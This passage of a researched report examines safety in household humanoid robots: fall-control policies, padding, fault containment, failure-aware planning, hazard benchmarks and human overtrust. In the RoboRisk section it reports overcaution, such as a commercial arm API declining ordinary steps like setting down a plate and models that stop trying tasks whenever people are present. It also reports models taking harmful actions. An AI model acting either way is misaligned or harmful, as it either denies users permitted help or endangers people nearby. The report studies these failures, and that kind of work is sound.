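When the predictor reports a fall, a second network takes control of all 29 joints. This protective policy learned by trial and error in simulation, where it lost points for damage to the robot. Its penalty for hitting the ground has roughly this form:

penalty = average of wᵢ(fᵢ − mᵢg) + 0.3 × largest wᵢ(fᵢ − mᵢg)

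Here fᵢ is the contact force on body part i, mᵢg is the weight of that part, and negative differences count as zero. The weighting wᵢ is 1,000 for delicate parts such as the head and hands, 1 for parts such as the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for sturdy ones such as the torso, thighs and elbows. Further penalties apply when the force or torque on a joint exceeds its rating.

The policy first trained with simplified body shapes, starting from random poses just above the ground. It then trained with detailed shapes and realistic falls that the predictor had flagged. Each practice fall was short so that the brief impact wouldn't get lost among long, uninformative stretches. Training took 280 hours of GPU time.

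The robot learned to pull in its legs and lower its pelvis, so that its lower body usually lands first. In a sideways fall, it turns to land on its torso. It braces with its elbows, flips its hands out of the way and sometimes twists its waist by 180 degrees, which no person could do. In more than 5,000 simulated falls, it did much better than three simpler responses:

| Response to the fall | Peak contact force | Peak joint torque | Head or hand impacts |
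|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 N | 613 N m | 99% |
| Hold a stiff standing pose | 3,132 N | 402 N m | 82% |
| Damping | 3,138 N | 304 N m | 56% |
| SafeFall | 1,279 N | 132 N m | 0.7% |

SafeFall's often-quoted reductions of 68 per cent in contact force and 78 per cent in joint torque are relative to a robot that keeps trying to walk. Compared with damping, it reduced contact force by 59 per cent. These figures all come from simulation. In tests on a real G1, which was pushed, tripped while running at 3 m/s and allowed to step off a 30 cm platform, peak impulse (force added up over a tenth of a second) was 22 per cent lower than with damping. That is a real improvement, but much smaller than you would expect from the headline figures. SafeFall also works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground.

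### Padding that stiffens on impact

Padding can soften a fall even if the robot hasn't predicted it. The tests in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, published in January 2026, used a material that is soft when pressed slowly but stiffens within a millisecond when hit hard. When the researchers dropped a 5 kg weight onto it from 1 m, a 6 mm layer cut the peak force by 70 per cent and a 12 mm layer by 87 per cent. They then simulated 1,300 falls to find where their 42 kg robot, PM01, needed the most padding.

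The robot broke after one or two hard falls without padding but survived more than thirty with it. The padding lowered the median pressure on the robot from 19.5 to 11.3 MPa and reduced the area under more than 10 MPa from 674.8 to 142.6 cm².

The researchers also found that the padding reduced the pressure the robot put on its surroundings. The highest pressure dropped from 122.8 to 71.6 MPa on the floor under its torso, and from 19.4 to 8.0 MPa when its arm struck a punching bag. But 8.0 MPa is still more than twice the highest pain-based clamping limit in ISO/TS 15066, and a test on a punching bag doesn't show how badly the padded arm would hurt an adult or a child.

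### Where the robot lands

SafeFall penalizes a newton of force on the robot's head 2,000 times as heavily as one on its torso, but it has no penalty for force on a bystander because its simulation has no bystanders. The policy also receives no camera images, so it can't detect a baby on the floor. If a child is lying where the robot comes down, SafeFall may protect the robot's cameras by landing its torso on her. The padding study measured impacts on a floor and a bag, but its falling policy is also meant to bring the padded parts down first, wherever they land.

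Protecting the robot also protects people to some extent. A robot that pulls in its legs and lowers its pelvis has less height to fall from and can hit a smaller area. A robot of NEO's height that falls rigidly can hit any point within 1.68 m of its feet, an area of almost 9 m². If it folds to half its height before toppling, that area shrinks to a quarter.

Durability could also make falls more common. *SafeFall* recommends its system partly because it lets researchers try "more aggressive control strategies" without destroying the hardware. That is sensible in a laboratory, but in a home the repair bill is one of the maker's main reasons to prevent falls, and a robot that gets up undamaged may keep falling for months before anyone fixes the cause.

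Other recent work has the same priority. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a robot explore many ways of falling to find those that damage it least. *Robot Crash Course* (2025) also takes a smaller robot's sensitive parts into account.

Azulay, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids*, added a depth camera so that a G1 can adapt its fall to stairs and slopes. They trained the policy on nine recordings of people falling and getting up on flat ground, then on simulated terrain. When someone pushes the robot towards a staircase, it puts out its arms and catches itself on the steps. This fills a gap in SafeFall, but the policy uses the camera only to detect the shape of the ground. It was not trained with people nearby, so it might treat a crawling child as a bump in the floor and brace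 a hand on her.

### Steering a fall away from people

*Safe Fall* (Yun, Goswami and Sakagami, 2009) proposed changing the direction of a robot's fall through stepping and body movement. Goswami, Yun and colleagues later built a controller, described in *Direction-Changing Fall Control of Humanoid Robots*. If people or objects are nearby, it scores each direction and tries to make the robot fall towards the safest one. Otherwise, it makes the robot fall in the way that damages it least.

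A robot topples over an edge of its support area, the patch of floor enclosed by its feet. The method changes the direction of the fall by having the robot lift a foot or take a step, which moves that edge. The robot can also swing its arms and body to turn a little further.

Goswami and colleagues used a NAO, a humanoid small enough to stand on a table, to test whether a robot can change the direction of its fall. They divided the area in front of it into four sectors, put dolls in three of them and pushed the robot from behind. In the four trials they show, it fell into the empty sector each time. In another test, lifting its right leg turned a forward fall into one almost directly to the right.

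The experiment is encouraging, but its conditions were far from those of a living room. The controller assumes that the position of every object is known, so the robot didn't have to find the dolls. Its motors sometimes stalled under the load, so the same push didn't always give the same result. A full-size humanoid has far more weight to redirect than a NAO, though it falls more slowly. Goswami and colleagues put a full-size fall after a mild push at 0.8 to 0.9 seconds.

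Steering a fall also needs early warning. In the rod model, if a robot of the G1's height starts from a 3-degree lean, then by 0.41 seconds before impact it is leaning 24 degrees and its head is half a metre off to one side. At 0.70 seconds before impact, it is leaning only 9 degrees and has a better chance of taking a useful step. But SafeFall's predictor raises nearly three times as many false alarms when it gives that much warning. Turning the fall by 45 degrees would move the point where the G1's head lands by about 1 m, so the benefit could be large.

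No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to steer a full-size humanoid's fall away from people. The closest is perhaps *BARE* (2026), which trains a G1 to dodge fast-approaching objects. It estimates the collision risk for each part of the robot's body and moves the joints to make room, but only while the robot is upright, and it doesn't control falls.

Much of what a modern version would need already exists. A developer could add simulated people to SafeFall's training, give the policy their positions, and penalize hitting a person more heavily than breaking the robot's head. The robot would then sometimes have to wreck itself to avoid hitting a child. It would also need to know where everyone is, including a toddler behind its legs, which is probably harder than controlling the fall. If there were people on every side, its best option would be to fold up and sink straight down.

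### Legs or wheels in a home

The main argument for legs is that homes have stairs, raised thresholds and narrow gaps between furniture, and a walking robot can in principle go wherever its owner goes. For safety, 1X relies on the low weight, soft covering and tendon drive of its legged robot, NEO. Sunday and Hello Robot chose wheels, which limit their robots to one floor but keep them standing if the power fails.

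NEO's low weight is a serious point in its favour. Modelled as a uniform rod, the 77 kg Memo would topple with about 640 J, 2.6 times as much energy as NEO. If harm rose in proportion to energy, Memo would be safer only if it tipped over less than about 40 per cent as often as NEO fell. Memo should easily meet that condition because it needs no power to stand, unless children often climb on it.

For a family with small children and everything on one floor, wheels therefore look safer for now. Legs make the most sense in a house with stairs, but stairs are also where a fall does the most harm and where SafeFall doesn't yet work.

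## Containing faults in software and planning

A robot's software can crash, freeze or send a wildly wrong command to a motor. Developers have good tools against these faults, and other software can often catch them before anyone gets hurt. The tools are much weaker when the software runs without errors but has a mistaken picture of the room, which can lead the robot to set down a mug of hot tea where a toddler can reach it.

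### Sprout's layers

*Fauna Sprout* describes three layers of safety in Fauna's design for its small humanoid. The lowest layer is the light, soft body, the middle layer is a safety subsystem with its own processors, and the top layer is a set of safeguards in the programs that plan and control movement.

Sprout's main computer handles vision, mapping and planning, and the developers who buy the robot add their own programs to it. Fauna limits how much of the computer each program can use, so a badly written one shouldn't leave too little for the programs that control movement. The main computer sends motion commands to small embedded controllers, which run the fast motor control loops and keep their timing however busy the main computer is. The safety subsystem also runs on embedded processors. It monitors the robot in real time, reads distance sensors on the torso and enforces limits on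 the robot as a whole.

Fauna claims that these limits hold "even under application-level faults", for example when a developer's navigation program crashes. The claim doesn't extend to losing the whole main computer, and Fauna reports no tests of either case. Both would be easy to test by killing programs at random while Sprout walks, then disconnecting the main computer and recording what happens. Cutting the power isn't a safe response because a two-legged robot could fall, and Fauna doesn't explain what would keep Sprout upright if the main computer failed.

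A state machine controls Sprout's changes of posture. This program is always in one of a fixed list of states and can move between them only along permitted routes. The states include standing, walking, kneeling and crawling, and each has its own learned policies and checks on posture and joint angles. To change state, the robot performs a short movement that Fauna trained on motion-capture recordings and animations. The state machine can block this movement, or abort it if the robot is heading for an unsafe posture. Requests to kneel can come from a remote operator, a navigation program or a language model, and they all go through the same checks.

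The learned policies don't drive the motors directly either. A policy outputs a target, such as an angle for the elbow, and a simple controller turns the distance to the target into a torque:

τ = k_p × (θ_target − θ) − k_d × θ′

Here θ is the joint's angle and θ′ its speed. The constant k_p acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards the target, and k_d acts like a damper. Suppose k_p is 50 N m per radian and a faulty policy suddenly asks for an angle 2 radians away. The controller would then demand 100 N m. But a motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, so a current limit can hold the joint to, say, 20 N m. Power is torque times speed, so a 60 W limit would let the joint keep up that torque only below 3 radians a second. (These numbers are invented, since Fauna doesn't publish its limits for each joint.)

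Together the layers should catch a good range of faults:

| Fault | What should catch it |
|---|---|
| A developer's program crashes or uses too much computing power | Limits on each program; separate motor controllers |
| A policy demands a violent movement | Current and power limits |
| A program asks for a change of posture at a bad moment | State machine |
| The camera misses an obstacle in front of the torso | Distance sensors, if the obstacle is in their view |
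| A motor overheats | Monitoring, with beeps and pulsing orange lights |
| The robot mistakes drain cleaner for juice | Nothing |

In the last case, Sprout could hand the bottle to a child without breaking any of its limits. Its posture is permitted, its arm moves gently and its fingertips press with less than 12 N. The lower layers check the robot's own body and the space around it, so they would not catch a mistake about what is in the bottle. Fauna's top layer includes vision software that supports decisions, but that software is the most likely to have made the mistake. Fauna also leaves much of this judgement to its customers. Sprout comes without a finished conversational agent, though it has tools that let a language model change its posture, walk it across a room or make it shake hands.

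Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but few go all the way through the stack. If three layers each miss one fault in ten, and they miss independently, only one fault in a thousand gets past all three. But the body and the safety processors always miss the drain cleaner, so protection depends entirely on the robot's ability to recognise the bottle.

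### Planning for a dropped jug

A robot can also limit the harm from a fault before the fault happens, through the route it takes and the way it holds things. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, propose that it should choose its path by minimising

Σ_t [ V(x_t, x_{t−1}) + w × Σ_j Σ_i P_t(x_t, e_i, r_j | failure) × S(e_i, r_j) ]

V measures the movement from one position x to the next, for instance by distance or time. The robot has up to three hazardous parts r_j, namely its body, the object it carries and whatever is inside that object. The e_i are the people, pets and things nearby. P is the chance that r_j harms e_i if the robot fails at that moment, S is how severe that harm would be, and the weight w sets how much extra movement the robot will accept for safety.

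Suppose a robot has to carry a jug of hot water past a woman sitting at a table. It can walk straight past with the jug on her side, walk straight past with the jug on its far side, or take a detour around the table. In this invented example the whole trip counts as one step, and the three middle columns of the upper rows show the chance of harm if the robot fails:

| | Jug on her side | Jug on the far side | Detour | Severity |
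|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's body hits her | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 8 |
| Jug hits her | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0 | 3 |
| Hot water reaches her | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Sum of chance × severity | 5.4 | 1.9 | 0.7 | |
| Distance | 4 m | 4 m | 6 m | |
| Total cost with w = 0.5 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 6.3 | |

The robot moves the jug to its other hand and walks straight past. It would take the detour only if w were above about 1.6. A planner that only avoided collisions would rate the two direct routes equally, because the robot touches nobody on either. A planner with a wide no-go zone around every person would always take the detour, and in a small kitchen it might find no route at all.

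This formula includes two of the three terms in expected harm, exposure and severity, but leaves out the fault rate. Nguyen and colleagues omit it deliberately because they treat failures as inevitable and impossible to detect in time. The planner therefore doesn't need failure statistics, which nobody has, but it can't account for places where failure is more likely, such as a raised threshold or a wet floor. Because the formula adds its terms together, a shorter walk can also outweigh a serious burn if w is low enough, so a developer may want to forbid some options outright.

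### The FailBench test

Nguyen and colleagues tested the safety part of the formula in FailBench, a simulator they built for injecting faults into robots. It lists 19 faults, including seized joints, drifting sensors, weak grips and power loss, but this test used only dropped objects. A simulated robot arm picked up an object from a table and placed it on another one, along four paths. Red objects on the table had a severity of 10 and white ones a severity of 2. The arm followed each path 60 times, with a 25 per cent chance of dropping the object at a random moment.

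To predict the harm, they drew a box around the carried object and a box around each object on the table, and compared the boxes from above. The chance of contact was the area where two boxes overlapped, as a share of the smaller box. These were the results:

| Path | Movement cost | Predicted safety cost | Total (w = 1) | Observed safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
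| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The prediction correctly identified the safest and the most harmful path, but it rated path 1 as slightly safer than path 3, and path 1 turned out eight times worse. It also made the paths look far too similar, since predicted harm differed by a factor of less than two and observed harm by a factor of about 20. With w set to 1, as in the test, a planner would choose path 2, where drops did the most harm, because its total is lowest by 0.012. With w above about 1.2, it would choose path 3.

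Nguyen and colleagues describe the observed costs as averages over all runs, but the values make more sense as averages over exactly 15 drops, which is a quarter of the 60 runs. An average of 5.6 over 60 runs would mean about 22 points of harm per drop, more than twice the highest severity. As averages over 15 drops, the four values equal 50/15, 84/15, 6/15 and 4/15, and all four numerators are possible sums of tens and twos.

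If that reading is right, and each drop hit at most one object, then seven or eight of the 15 drops on path 2 hit a red object. On path 1, three to five did, and on paths 3 and 4, none did. The difference between paths 3 and 4 is one extra hit on a white object, which is not evidence that either path is worse. The difference between paths 1 and 3 could also be luck. Path 2 does seem to be much worse than path 3, although it was predicted to be only 18 per cent worse.

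The overlap rule probably explains much of this, because it assumes that a dropped object lands straight below the gripper and stays there. An object that slips out of a gripper 30 cm above the table while the arm moves at 0.5 m/s lands about 12 cm further on, and may then bounce or roll. The rule would also put the chance of contact at zero for a jug of boiling water that passes 5 cm to the side of a child's shoulder. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their contact model is too simple for realistic predictions, and suggest training a neural network on simulated failures instead.

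Planning for failure looks sound, but this way of predicting contact isn't ready to guide a robot around people. The test involved no people or liquids, and the robot never fell. The researchers also entered the severities by hand, whereas a robot in a home would have to work out for itself that the water is hot and that the small shape on the rug is a baby.

### Knives, stoves and table edges

Many household hazards depend on what objects are and what they are for. A robot arm can follow a collision-free path and still lower a phone into a bowl of water. Rules about speed and distance don't cover such hazards, and tests often omit them. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for language models that direct a humanoid, checks only rules with numerical thresholds. It leaves rules such as "do not hand the tool blade-first" for future work.

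Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026), in *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*, propose listing hazards first and then training the robot on them. They illustrate their five steps with a humanoid that puts a can on a table in a kindergarten. Developers first list everything worth protecting, such as the children, the staff and the furniture. They then list how each could come to harm; for instance, a falling object could hit a child. Next they describe a chain of events that leads to harm, such as the robot putting the can 2 cm from the edge, a child bumping the table and the can falling. They simulate thousands of versions of this scene with different tables, cans and lighting, and label each placement as safe if the can is more than 10 cm from the edge. Finally, they train the robot's software to find table edges reliably and to override any plan that breaks the 10 cm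 rule.

This method turns a vague worry into something a developer can measure, and it leaves a record an inspector could check. But Odinokov and Yavorskiy, of the company SafePi.ai, report no trained model or results. The example also shows how much depends on the rule. Ten centimetres may be enough for a can of beans, but the same rule would label a mug of hot tea safe even though a toddler can easily reach that far. And the method covers only hazards that somebody thought to list, which is a serious limit in a home.

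General-purpose AI models, like those behind chatbots, might fill some of the gaps because their training data describes so many accidents. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test this. The second version, presented in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), drew on American emergency-department reports, such as one about a three-year-old with his grandmother's pill in his mouth. The best models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in over 90 per cent of written scenarios, but did worse with videos. When asked for the last moment at which someone could have prevented an injury in a video, the most accurate model came within half a second in 56 per cent of cases. The models did worst when they had to apply the robot's own limits, such as a maximum load, to a picture. They pointed to an object that violated those limits in 38.6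 to 75 per cent of cases.

Newer models do far better on such rules. Gemini Robotics ER 2, a July 2026 model that plans a robot's work and leaves the movements to a separate policy, followed safety instructions 97.9 per cent of the time, according to Google DeepMind scores reproduced in Utomo's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026). Its predecessor, only a few months older, scored 47.2 per cent. Even at the newer model's rate, a robot that met 50 such situations a day would break about one instruction a day. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) forbids users to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. This appears to include carrying boiling water through a family kitchen.

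The latest version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with the same model. It measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, correctly predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). These tests are closer to a home robot's decisions than questions about pictures are.

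A model can answer questions about danger correctly and still act dangerously. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave current general-purpose models direct control of a robot arm for a benchmark called RoboRisk, which has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. Some tasks were harmful requests, and others included a hazard along the way or a sudden event, such as a cat jumping into the laundry basket just as the arm brings a dumbbell. A run counted as harmful if it caused harm or created a clear danger of it, for instance by moving a knife over someone's hand.

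| Model | Harmful, simulated | Safe success, simulated | Harmful, real arm | Safe success, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9% | 75% | 2 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11% | 79% | 2 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18% | 72% | 5 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61% | 23% | Not tested | Not tested |

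Astra carried a cup of milk straight over a power strip. Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water, and in another task it served a pear to a user who had just mentioned a pear allergy. Zhu and colleagues designed every task around a hazard, so harm rates for ordinary chores should be much lower. Some of the harm caused by Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Luna came from clumsy movement, not poor judgement. Even so, the better models clearly had the knowledge to avoid many of these mistakes and didn't always use it. When Zhu and colleagues gave Astra a written safety policy and had a second model review its actions, Astra's harm rate in simulation fell from 11 per cent to zero, and it completed slightly more tasks safely.

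Some systems failed by being too cautious. The Dream API, a commercial service that controls robot arms, caused no harm in 39 simulated runs, but it achieved safe success in only 28.2 per cent of them, all in the two categories where refusing or stopping in time is enough to succeed. After a user mentioned a peanut allergy, it wouldn't put down a plate. On the real arm, four of the five general-purpose models never safely moved a cleaver around a person's hand or handed over a small knife, and in many trials they didn't try. The two GPT models among them rarely declined such tasks in simulation, a difference Zhu and colleagues call the "Human-Presence Gap". Refusing to pass someone a knife is harmless, but a robot that freezes whenever people are around is of little use in a home.

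### Noticing failures and asking for help

A robot that notices a small failure can stop before it becomes hazardous. The robot can easily tell from the position of its fingers that its gripper has closed on nothing. To notice a lid that isn't quite on, or a puddle behind the kettle, it has to understand what its cameras show.

Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model now uses video instead of still images to detect spills, slips and misalignments. In the scores that Utomo copied, its judgements from video of whether a task had succeeded were correct 82.4 per cent of the time, up from 76.0 per cent for its predecessor. Asked to place a task's progress in one of five 20 per cent bands, it chose correctly 57.4 per cent of the time. When it had to find the exact moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, its average error was 0.96 seconds,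 or about 48 ml of hot coffee at a pouring rate of 50 ml a second.

Hansen and Xu also found that the model halts a humanoid when a person comes near and lets it resume only when the area is clear. But the model is too slow to be the only protection. Utomo notes that the live version accepts one camera image per second, so someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s comes 1.6 m closer between images. Google DeepMind warned that a similar feature in an earlier model was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Simple distance sensors on a separate processor, like Sprout's, are better suited to stopping the robot when someone comes near, although they can't tell a child from a chair.

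False alarms are the main obstacle to more sensitive detectors, because most actions succeed. Suppose one action in 100 fails, and a detector judges both failures and successes correctly 82.4 per cent of the time. That figure comes from judging whole tasks, so this is only an illustration. In 1,000 actions, the detector would catch about 8 of the 10 failures and raise about 174 false alarms. At the pace of Figure's dishwasher video, roughly 600 actions in 40 minutes, the owner would get two or three false alarms a minute. To limit false alarms to one per 600 actions, the detector could misjudge only about 0.17 per cent of successful actions.

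The right sensitivity depends on what is at stake. A robot should ask for help when

p > cost of asking / cost of the failure

where p is the chance of a failure that the answer would prevent. If an interruption costs the owner half a minute and a spilled glass of cold water costs five minutes of mopping, the robot should ask when p is above 10 per cent. If the glass holds boiling water and a family would consider a scald 10,000 times as bad as an interruption, the threshold drops to 0.01 per cent. No robot can estimate its own chance of failure that finely. In practice it would have to ask every time, or leave boiling water alone.

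A robot that asks people for help when it is uncertain won't ask if it mistakes a bottle's contents for juice with high confidence. People also stop paying attention to a robot that asks too often, and may approve whatever it suggests or turn the questions off. A second model may catch a confident mistake, as in the RoboRisk tests, but less reliably if it was trained on similar data and uses the same camera.

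Asking also brings the owner within reach of a robot that may be faulty, unless a remote operator answers instead. A robot that freezes while holding a full jug of hot water is still dangerous, so it is better for the robot to ask before picking up the jug, or to put it down well away from the edge before asking.

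## Friendly appearance and people's tolerance of mistakes

Fauna gave its small humanoid Sprout motorised eyebrows to make it likeable and easier to understand, because the company wants Sprout to be "approachable" as well as safe. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Amazon is rebuilding its home-robot effort around Sprout, so the design may reach many more families.

"Approachable" can mean three different things. A robot is physically harmless if it can't do anyone much injury. It seems harmless if people feel at ease near it. It is readable if people can tell what state it is in and what it will do next. A car's indicators make it readable without making it any lighter or friendlier. NEO's knitted suit makes it look gentle, but the robot inside still weighs 30 kg. A bare metal arm could be too weak to bruise anyone and still look frightening. Makers worry about robots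 that are safe but look scary, because people won't buy them, but a robot that looks gentle and can hurt someone is worse for a family.

### How designers make a robot approachable

Sprout is about as tall as a four-year-old, so adults look down at it. heise online's *Fauna Robotics launches Sprout humanoid robot for research and development* describes its soft, rubber-like covering and antenna-shaped eyebrows. Tau Robotics in San Francisco dresses the cleaning robots it hires out in company uniforms and gives them names such as Chelsea and Elon, according to Live Science's *Would you trust a humanoid robot with your household chores?* (2026). Even so, Foley (2026), in *The Tesla Optimus's new rival is better dressed*, wouldn't feel "at ease" with such a humanoid at home.

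Slow, quiet movement also helps people relax. For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), Zhong and Schmiedel interviewed residents, staff and relatives at a nursing home about a robot that would accompany residents to therapy, and concluded that earlier researchers had paid too little attention to calmness. But a very quiet robot can startle people by coming up behind them unnoticed.

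Most industrial humanoids have a blank, glossy head, and several social robots show a face on a screen. Fauna wanted Sprout's expressions to come from physical parts, so it gave the robot lights, eyebrows and a neck that turns its head towards things. Owners can also decorate the head with toy bricks.

*Fauna Sprout* describes how the robot's software selects what to express. Many small programs each monitor part of the robot's state, such as the battery, microphone or navigation system, and propose settings for some of the lights, sounds, eyebrows and head movements. The software merges these proposals into one command. For example, it can blend two light patterns or replace an older eyebrow position with a newer one. Safety alerts override everything else, so if a motor overheats while Sprout is dancing, the orange warning should replace the light show.

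Fauna's examples mostly show the robot's current state, such as spinning lights while it works out an answer. A sign of its next move would be more useful to someone standing nearby. Developers could program Sprout to look left before it steps left, since its neck allows it. Even good signals have limits, though. A two-year-old doesn't know what pulsing orange means, and a fall is over too quickly for a warning light to help much. Signals can also express only what the software has worked out, so if Sprout mistook drain cleaner for juice, it would hand over the bottle without any sign of concern. Fauna says its signals improve trust and engagement, but it reports no test of whether people understand them.

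### What people expect from a robot's looks

An adult-sized humanoid with five-fingered hands looks as if it can do whatever an adult can, so people may be disappointed when it drops a cup. A child-sized robot with simple grippers looks less capable, and people may be more forgiving of its mistakes.

A friendly appearance could plausibly make people more tolerant of a robot's mistakes, but the best-known experiments on faulty robots don't test this, because each used only one robot. Researchers sometimes explain forgiveness by the Pratfall Effect, the psychological finding that people become more attractive when they make a mistake. The usual explanation for this effect is that a blunder makes a superior person seem less distant, which would, if anything, help an impressive robot more than a modest one.

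A robot's appearance is only one source of people's expectations. Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) point out in *To err is robot* that people get their ideas about robots from the media, which often show them as flawless, and that they expect products they have paid for to work. In *The impact of peoples' personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, by Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2018), one participant asked "How much did I pay for the robot?" and would have been less tolerant if it was expensive. Sprout costs about $50,000 and NEO $20,000, so a modest appearance may not make their buyers much more tolerant of mistakes.

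### Liking a faulty robot

Mirnig and colleagues asked 45 people, mostly students, to answer questions from a small NAO robot and build things from Lego for it. For 21 of them, the researchers had the robot make eight mistakes. It interrupted people, got stuck repeating a word, failed to grasp an object and told them to throw blocks on the floor. These 21 people rated its likeability 4.30 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.93 from the 24 people whose robot made no mistakes. The two groups rated its intelligence about the same (3.33 and 3.23).

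The result is weaker than its fame suggests. The difference in likeability was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and it would not be significant after a standard correction for the three ratings that the researchers compared. The mistakes were also harmless, since the robot stood on a desk about 1.5 m away. People who laugh when a desktop robot stutters may react differently to a 30 kg robot stumbling towards their child.

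### Obeying a faulty robot

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which 40 people came to a house for lunch with a "friend". The friend was out, and the friend's robot received them. With some visitors the robot worked properly, and with others it drove the wrong way and got their choices wrong. It then asked everyone to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and log in to the friend's laptop with a password it gave them.

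People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy than the working one, but they did what it asked about as often. Whether the action could be undone had more effect on whether they complied. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), a follow-up by the same group, reported that 26 of the 40 participants had described following instructions without questioning them. Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment, so some of this obedience was probably to the researchers.

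*In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a Georgia Tech experiment that tested whether people would obey a robot in a mock fire. Forty-two volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. With some of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. After the volunteers reached the meeting room, smoke filled the corridor and an alarm went off. The robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back, away from the marked door they had come in through.

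*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just watched it fail. In smaller tests with other volunteers, people began to doubt the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers thought the volunteers may have guessed that they were in no danger, or followed the robot to be polite. The researchers also suspected that the robot had become an authority figure. If so, people can trust a robot too much without finding it cute.

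Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, showed 176 people a video in which a family health robot says at 4 pm that it is time for the user's medicine, but the user remembers the medicine being due at 5 pm. Of the 166 participants who chose one of these times, 113 (68 per cent) chose the robot's.

Half the participants saw a warmer robot that greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations and gestured as it spoke. Of these, 74 per cent followed the robot, compared with 62 per cent of those who saw the plainer version. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect of warmth, but a study of this size could easily miss a real difference of 12 percentage points. Following the robot also may not have been a mistake, because a stored schedule is often more accurate than someone's memory.

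The older finding that people readily follow robots has therefore held up, though in a gentler test with an imaginary user. Wagner, who worked on the fire experiment, still concludes in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024) that people tend to overtrust robots. Because of this risk, *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) proposes that robots in an evacuation should keep out of people's way instead of guiding them. That would suit a home robot too, as long as it doesn't stop in the hallway.

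### How quickly trust returns

People do notice failures, but they seem to judge them by how clumsy they look. In an online experiment by Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, 326 people watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video they bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss, and said how confident they were. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot). It changed as follows after a single video:

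| What the robot did | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without picking it up | −3.4 |
| Froze for 15 seconds and gave up | −2.5 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug instead | −1.7 |
| Threw away a stapler instead | −0.7 |
| Threw away a reusable thermos flask instead | +0.2 |
| Put the bottle in the bin | +1.3 |

With only about 30 people per video, the differences among the five failures narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for safety, because freezing is often the safest thing an uncertain robot can do, yet it lowered people's confidence in the robot much more than smoothly throwing away the wrong object did. Of the people who saw the thermos video, 42 per cent thought the robot had succeeded. A robot that picks up the wrong bottle without hesitating is more dangerous in a home than one that can't pick up any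 bottle, and its owner may be less likely to notice the mistake.

Confidence also returned quickly. After watching the robot succeed, people bet on it again, whichever failure they had seen. That is sensible for towels but not for rare hazards, because a robot that makes one dangerous error every few months will reassure its owner with thousands of successes in between. People may even get used to repeated errors. In tests of a robot that bathes people, *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) found that ratings of the robot's reliability dropped when it began to make mistakes, then almost recovered even though the mistakes continued.

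These bets seem to contradict the earlier experiments, in which failures hardly changed what people did. This may be because the bettors were predicting the same task they had just seen go wrong, whereas Salem's visitors and the volunteers in the mock fire got a new kind of request. People may treat a failure as evidence about one task and not about the robot's judgement in general. If so, an owner who has seen the robot drop a towel may not be more careful when it offers to carry the soup.

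### Does a friendly look cause accidents?

The main objection to approachable design is that it may expose people more to the robot's failures. A child who likes a robot will spend more time within its reach, hugging it, climbing on it and playing next to it, and parents who find it charming may stop watching.

As a rough estimate, suppose Sprout and NEO fall equally often and harm is proportional to impact energy. In the rod model, Sprout hits a standing child with 8 J and NEO with 100 J. Sprout's friendliness would cancel out this advantage only if it kept the child within reach more than 12 times as long as NEO does. For a child lying on the floor, the energies are 97 and 218 J, so 2.2 times as long would be enough. A toddler who likes to play at Sprout's feet could easily exceed that. The risk would be greater if a company put Sprout's eyebrows on a 60 kg robot, because friendliness would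 then increase exposure with no reduction in weight to offset it.

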